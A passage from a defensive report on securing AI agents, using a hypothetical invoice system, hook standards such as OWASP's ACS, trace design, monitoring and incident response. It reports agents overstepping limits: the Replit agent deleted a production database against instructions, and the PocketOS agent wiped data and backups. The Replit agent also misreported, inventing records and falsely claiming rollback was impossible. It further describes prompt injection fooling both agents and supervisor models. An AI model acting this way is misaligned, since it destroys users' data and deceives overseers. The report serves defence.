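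The main objection is that prompt injection can also work on the supervisor, because it is a language model too and has the same difficulty separating instructions from data. In Meta's AgentDojo experiment, AlignmentCheck read only the agent's messages and not the tool results that contained the attacks. Hostile text then reaches the supervisor only if the agent repeats it. But the supervisor also can't tell that an account number is wrong if it never sees the invoice or the bank register.

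The same text can fool both the agent and the model supervising it. Suppose an injection fools the agent 2% of the time, and the supervisor misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack succeeds 0.4% of the time. If every text that fools the agent also fools the supervisor, the rate stays at 2%. Using a supervisor from another developer helps, but perhaps not much, because many of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition also worked on other models.

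*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It therefore recommends that trusted code outside the model enforce each policy, though the policy itself may have to change with the task. It acknowledges that a correctly enforced policy may still not express what people intended. Turning a loosely worded task into exact rules remains an open research problem.

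AI supervisors can still judge text and unusual actions, provided that they have less authority than the fixed rules. The company can let a supervisor hold an action or send it to a clerk, without letting it approve anything that a rule blocks. An attacker who fools the supervisor could then hide an attack from it or delay a legitimate payment, but could not gain new access.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

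Rules and supervisors need a point in the agent's program where they can intervene. If each framework provides its own, a company that uses three frameworks may have to write the same rule three times. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), an open specification launched in May 2026, is meant to avoid this (Agent Control Standard, 2026). In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation and said it would extend its existing guidance towards practical enforcement.

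The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how platforms expose hooks and how policies work through them. A hook is a point where the agent's program pauses and gets a decision from other code. According to the launch announcement, a hook runs when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, executes code or calls another agent. A fixed policy or a supervising "Guardian Agent" can then allow, deny or modify the action.

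OWASP's *Supported hooks* describes what a check receives in AOS, a closely similar design. For a tool call, this includes the tool, its inputs, the agent's instructions and the agent's stated reasoning. A hijacked model may have written that reasoning, so a policy shouldn't rely on it. In one example, the check runs when a payments agent is about to save a company's bank account number in its memory. The invoice agent's notes became dangerous through the same kind of save, and a check at that point could have refused the entry.

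ACS has two other layers. One adds agent actions to common log formats, and the other produces a bill of materials that changes as the agent's components change.

The standard doesn't specify what a company should allow. In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Montenegro (2026) argues that people authorise an agent's goal and not its individual actions, and that no check can later reconstruct a decision nobody recorded. An accounts manager may have told the invoice agent to handle supplier invoices without deciding whether it could pay early to get a discount. A hook can pause that payment, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it. Montenegro also expects the economics of agent platforms to work against a single universal system.

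The specification is also new, and launched as version 0.1.0, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). A roadmap in a copy of the project's code (Agent Control Standard) schedules the MCP extension for denying and modifying actions for version 3. Security vendors have done much of the work. Fogel's company, Pillar, was a founding contributor, and staff of Zenity, which sells security for agents, coordinated the project at launch. The licence is open, so a company can use the specification without buying from either vendor.

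Buyers should also check which ACS a product supports, because Microsoft's toolkit includes a separate specification, the *Agent Control Specification*, with the same initials and a similar purpose. Some frameworks have their own hooks. In Strands Agents, a check can return one of five results, including one that pauses for human approval and one that cancels the call and gives the model instructions for retrying.

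### Where the checks sit in the whole system

A check in the agent's own program is convenient, but an attacker who takes over that program can skip it. In Tallam's reference architecture, a component called the "reasoning plane" evaluates each action using the whole context, including who delegated the task and what the agent has already done. Separate controls on the network, identities, machines and data enforce its decision. For the invoice agent, these controls would be the proxy, the service that issues tokens, the sandbox and the payment system. An action goes ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms it.

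The architecture allows intervention at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the writing of the audit record. Besides allowing or denying an action, it offers six responses: pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action's arguments, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll it back. For example, if an invoice arrives before the goods, deferring the payment until the warehouse records the delivery is more useful than rejecting it and making the supplier resend the invoice.

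Making decisions in one place allows rules that depend on several systems, but it also creates a component whose failure stops everything. The delay should be small. For the core of the policy engine alone, Tallam measured decision times under ten microseconds, far less than the time an agent waits for its model. Tallam argues that the design is correct but does not formally prove it, and has not tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

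### The checks in the redesigned invoice system

The hypothetical company chooses a different combination for each part of its system. It enforces the payment rules in the payment system, where a fault in the payment program can't disable them.

| Part | Check | What happens to a doubtful case | Cases a day for a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | An input filter reads every email | A clerk handles the email, and no model reads it | About 20 |
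| Payment program | Fixed rules compare the proposal with the order, delivery, register and earlier payments | A clerk examines the payment individually | 30 |
| Reply program | Code checks the recipient and compares the text with the eight standard replies | The program sends nothing and alerts a developer | None |
| Drafting agent | Fixed rules limit it to one supplier's records, and a guard model looks for drafts that mention bank details or urgent deadlines | The clerk sees a warning above the draft | 200 drafts, with or without a warning |

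This review takes clerks about 8 hours and 40 minutes a day, at three minutes for each flagged email and two for each payment or draft. The drafts account for more than three quarters of that time, so the company would save more time by finding routine cases among the unusual emails than by loosening its payment rules.

It also has to decide what happens when a check stops working. If the payment rules are unavailable, payments wait, because a late payment usually costs less than a false one. If the input filter fails, emails wait for up to an hour and then go to the clerks, starting with those from suppliers whose invoices are due. The drafting agent can continue without its guard model, since a clerk reads every draft, but the screen has to show that the warning is off. Otherwise, the clerk might take a missing warning as a sign that the draft is safe.

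## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

A harmful action will probably get past all of these checks eventually, and the company may not notice for days. It then has to work out what happened, stop it from continuing and undo what it can. All three depend on what the system recorded at the time.

### What a trace has to contain

The hypothetical invoice company keeps the following records for every run.

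| Record | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|
| Every input and its source, such as the message number, the sender and a hash of each attachment | Which email did the hostile text come from? |
| The supplier records the agent read, with their source labels | Did an earlier run plant the false entry? |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tool descriptions and rules | Was this the system that the company tested? |
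| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Each refused call, and the rule that refused it | Were there earlier attempts? |
| The identity behind each call, and the person it acted for | Whose rights did the agent use? |
| Each approval, including what the screen showed | Could the clerk have noticed? |
| The payment or message number from the receiving system | Did the action really happen as the trace describes? |

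The last row would have exposed postmark-mcp, whose extra recipient appeared only in the email logs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools can act outside an agent's monitoring, and recommends independent systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. The company can run this comparison every night. Any email in the mail server's log without a matching tool call needs an explanation.

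Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agent logs grow large and repetitive. To reduce repetition, the company can store each version of the agent's instructions once and put only its hash in each trace. If each trace then takes 50 kilobytes, 2,000 runs a day produce about 37 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store but still slow to read.

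A complete trace also contains prices, bank accounts and any password that a supplier pasted into an email. The company therefore records a token's serial number instead of the token itself. It keeps the full text in an encrypted store that only two investigators can open, and uses times, tool names and amounts for everyday monitoring. The company keeps traces for 13 months, although deleting the full text after one month would leave less for a thief to steal. The drafting agent reads supplier records up to 12 months old, and the company needs to be able to find the email behind an old false entry.

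The traces also preserve any hostile text. An investigator who asks a model to summarise the traces exposes it to the same injection, so that model should have no tools.

### Why replays and the agent's own account can mislead

Feeding the same email to the agent again may not reproduce the harmful action, because of random sampling, changed records or an unannounced model update. Investigators are more likely to reproduce it if they give the model the context and tool results from the trace, in a test copy where no call has real effects. They also have to repeat the replay. If the email triggers the action 5% of the time, they need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

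Asking the agent is quicker but less reliable. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live production database. Help Net Security reports that he had told it to change nothing. The agent also invented thousands of records and falsely claimed that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state.

According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, however, Lemkin credited the rollback, although the agent had told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. The documentation referred to the development environment, so it didn't make clear whether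 rollback would work on a production database, but it gave Lemkin a good reason to try.

Trusting the agent could have led someone to abandon the data or overwrite it while rebuilding. After an incident, a person should therefore check the recovery options with the provider before anyone changes the damaged system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent only plans.

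An agent's admission of a mistake is no better as evidence than its assurance that nothing went wrong. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, quotes the agent's written explanation that it had guessed instead of checking. That is plausible, but the model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question from PocketOS's founder. The trace and the cloud provider's log can establish which command ran and whose token it used, but neither these records nor the agent's explanation can establish why the model chose that command.

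### Which signals to watch

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends watching for loops, sudden increases in calls, and changes in the mix of tools an agent uses. For the invoice system, the company also watches for new recipients and refused calls.

| Signal | What an attack could look like | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient or bank account | Data or money going to an attacker | A new supplier |
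| Unusual sequence of tools | A search through old records before a simple reply | A complicated question |
| High volume | A flood of hostile emails, or an agent stuck in a loop | The end of the month |
| Refused calls | A hijacked model trying what the rules allow | An outdated rule |

The daily number of payment proposals is easy to measure but reveals little, because one false payment among 300 doesn't noticeably change the count. If proposals arrive independently at an average of 300 a day, the standard deviation is about 17 (√300), so a day with more than 350 would be unusual. But real invoices cluster at the end of the month, so the company compares each day with the same point in earlier months.

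The most useful signals are events that should never happen. The attachment reader has no reason to open a network connection, and the drafting agent has no reason to request another supplier's records. Neither happens in normal operation, so a single occurrence deserves attention, unlike a single alarm from an input filter. The company can also add an invented supplier to the order database and watch for reads of its records, since no legitimate task would read them.

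The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. An attacker could exploit this by sending emails that trigger the restriction repeatedly until no work gets done. The company therefore stops only the affected run after one attempt at a forbidden action, and the whole program after three attempts in an hour.

#### How well detection works

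The best detection results come from tests with known kinds of incident. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had agents use a set of rules to check for incidents after each tool call. Each rule names a tool, describes a harmful state in plain language, such as a sensitive file in an unprotected folder, and explains how to repair it. The agent inspects its environment and decides whether the description fits. If it does, the agent carries out the repair and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

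With hand-written rules, the system detected 542 of 567 incidents with coding agents, all 143 in a simulated household and 44 of 47 with browser agents. It raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%, or about ten false alarms a day at 300 safe runs a day. The agents failed to complete 32 of the safe tasks for reasons other than false alarms, so the test included only 53 successfully completed tasks.

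These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for the invoice company. Xiao and colleagues based their rules on the benchmarks' own risk categories, but a real attacker may do something no rule describes. The agent also judges its own actions, so an injection that hijacks it could also distort the check. Safe tasks took 40–44% longer in the two settings where the researchers measured this.

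Detection also came after the action. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, the harm was irreversible, and the agent could only try to prevent a repeat. Checks took an average of 7 to 12 seconds, about as long as the nine seconds the agent at PocketOS needed to delete the database.

Monitoring for unusual behaviour could also miss an attack like the one in the procurement scenario, where the logs looked normal. The company should therefore treat a supplier's call about a missing payment as a possible sign of an attack too, and give clerks a direct way to stop the system.

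### Stopping the agent and finding the cause

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first removing an agent's access and blocking its outgoing connections, since this works even when nobody knows where the fault is. The company also shouldn't wait to find out whether there was an attacker. According to Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's report, an attacker could have exploited the same permissions that allowed the Replit deletion.

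1. **Halt the agent.** Ordinary code stops new runs, freezes the queues and suspends running sandboxes. Nobody asks the model to stop, because a hijacked model may not obey.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** The authorisation server refuses new tokens, and the receiving systems reject those already issued. Without that second measure, a ten-minute token would allow about six more payment proposals at the usual daytime rate.
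3. **Preserve the evidence.** Investigators copy the suspended sandboxes before anyone deletes them. They also save the traces, the memory, and the versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules. Checking only the model could miss a changed skill or tool description.
4. **Find the untrusted content.** Investigators work backwards from the harmful action to the record it relied on, the run that created that record, and the email which that run had read. They then search for other runs that read the same email or anything similar.
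5. **Clear contaminated memory.** Source labels identify the entries to delete, including later ones derived from the first. Other agents must not copy the false entries back from their own storage.
6. **Reverse the actions.** Urgent reversals, such as asking a bank to return a payment, can't wait for steps 3 to 5.
7. **Test before restarting.** Testers repeat the tests that the repair requires, with the incident added as a new case.

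*SoK* recommends regular rehearsals. During these, the company should press the real stop button in the test copy, because an untested button may leave a program running.

### Reversing what the agent did

A rollback works only on the company's own data. It can't bring back money or an email that has left the company. Those require a compensating action, a new action that makes up for the old one, such as a refund request or a correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Planarian that saves local data and records a compensating action for each remote change. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds, and none exists for a leaked price list.

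A careless reversal can cause new damage. Suppose the payment program sends a proposal and the connection fails before an answer arrives. If the program resends the proposal, the supplier may be paid twice. It should first check whether the payment system already has a proposal with that reference. Restoring a saved state carries the same risk, because the program may repeat actions it took after the save unless a separate record lists what it has already sent.

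Restoring only part of the system can be worse. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malicious files from a software project and records the project as verified. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the newer record, the agent may release the malicious project as safe, even if no attacker has tampered with the backup. The invoice company would have the same problem if it restored an old bank register but kept a newer list of accounts that staff had confirmed by phone. A false account in the old register could then appear to have been confirmed.

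The Australian Signals Directorate advises classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The company can move many of its actions into a safer class by adding a delay or a limit.

| Action | How reversible it is | Delay or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a supplier record | Fully, if the source label survives | Keep old versions |
| Deleting data | Only if a backup survives | Hide the data for 48 hours before deleting it |
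| Proposing a payment | Fully, until a clerk releases it | None needed |
| Paying a recently changed account | Only if the bank recovers the money | Wait 24 hours after release, with a daily cap |
| Sending a reply | Not at all once it has left | Wait ten minutes, with an hourly cap |
| Revealing confidential data | Not at all | Limit how many records one run can read |

A delay helps only with mistakes that someone discovers before the delay ends. If the company notices 90% of its false payments within a day, a 24-hour delay lets it cancel those. A payment cap limits the loss from the rest. Most suppliers already wait weeks for their money, so one more day makes little difference to them.

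The PocketOS incident shows why a delay before permanent deletion has to apply to every deletion method. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's cloud provider, Railway, kept data for 48 hours after a person deleted it on the website, but erased it immediately when a program requested the deletion. The agent used the second method. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

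Before that recovery, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, because its newer backups were stored with the live data and were lost with it. The founder spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends keeping backups where ordinary agents can't reach them, preventing agents from making them expire early, and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

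### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Two EU laws may require a report before the investigation is finished. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial entities such as banks. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, applies through national law to organisations in listed sectors. It covers medium-sized and larger organisations, and some types regardless of size, according to its scope article, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

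*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (European Commission, 2025) sets the time limits for DORA, and the NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022) sets its own.

| | DORA: major incidents | NIS2: significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident |
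| Second report | Within 72 hours of the first | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Within one month of the second report |

Under DORA, a bank that takes more than 24 hours to recognise an incident as major must report it within four hours of that decision. Help Net Security gives the limit as four hours but doesn't say when it starts. Some financial entities may send a report due at a weekend by noon on the next working day, but banks can't do this for the first two reports.

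Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss", or considerable damage to others. An attack that the company stopped in time may therefore count. The wording is unclear on whether the financial loss must also be severe, so the company should ask a lawyer before an incident occurs. The directive provides that notification doesn't in itself increase liability, which favours reporting doubtful cases.

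These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying them. The Council wants each country to have one entry point for reports, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the current deadlines still apply.

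### One incident, hour by hour

In this hypothetical incident, a developer lets the drafting agent save suppliers' contact details to spare the clerks some typing. The developer adds the new tool to the list of normal calls, so it triggers no alert, but nobody updates the map or repeats the tests. An attacker who has taken over a mailbox at the packaging supplier then emails an unusual question with a new phone number at the bottom. The email contains no hidden instruction for a filter to find, and the agent saves the number.

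On Monday, the attacker sends new bank details. A clerk phones the number in the supplier's record, the attacker answers, and the clerk changes the register. That afternoon, a colleague releases a payment of €4,180, which leaves on Tuesday after the 24-hour delay. A second payment, for €9,600, is due to leave on Wednesday at 15:00.

- **Wednesday, 09:00.** The supplier's bookkeeper phones to ask about the €4,180. The payment system shows that the money has gone, but she doesn't recognise the account.
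- **09:10.** The clerk presses the stop button, which halts every program and freezes payments to recently changed accounts, including the €9,600. She then asks the bank to recall the first payment, because the attacker may move the money within hours.
- **09:20.** The agent's owner revokes all the programs' credentials and blocks their outgoing connections. Nobody yet knows which program is at fault.
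- **09:45.** Investigators copy the traces, supplier records, register history and mail log to storage that none of the programs can reach.
- **10:30.** The register's history leads to Monday's phone call, and the number's source label leads to the attacker's first email. In 60 replays, the agent saves the number 58 times, because saving contact details is now part of its job.
- **11:30.** The new tool has saved 41 entries, and one of them gives a second supplier a false number. The investigators delete all 41. Staff take both suppliers' numbers from signed contracts, phone them and correct the register.
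- **13:00.** The company is in a sector that NIS2 covers. Its lawyer counts from 09:10, so an early warning is due by 09:10 on Thursday and a fuller notification by 09:10 on Saturday. The loss is small, but the attack could have reached every supplier, so the company decides to report it.
- **14:30.** The sorting, payment and reply programs pass a short test and restart with new credentials. The shutdown interrupted two payment proposals, so the payment program checks whether they arrived before sending anything again.
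- **Thursday.** Developers remove the new tool. Testers run the 300 attack wordings and the clean copies once each, then add the attacker's email and 20 variations to the permanent tests. The drafting agent restarts in the afternoon, after clerks have spent more than a day answering the unusual emails by hand.

On Friday, the bank reports that the attacker had already withdrawn the €4,180. The delay saved the €9,600. Accounts staff now confirm new bank details only by calling a phone number from a signed contract, which no program can edit.
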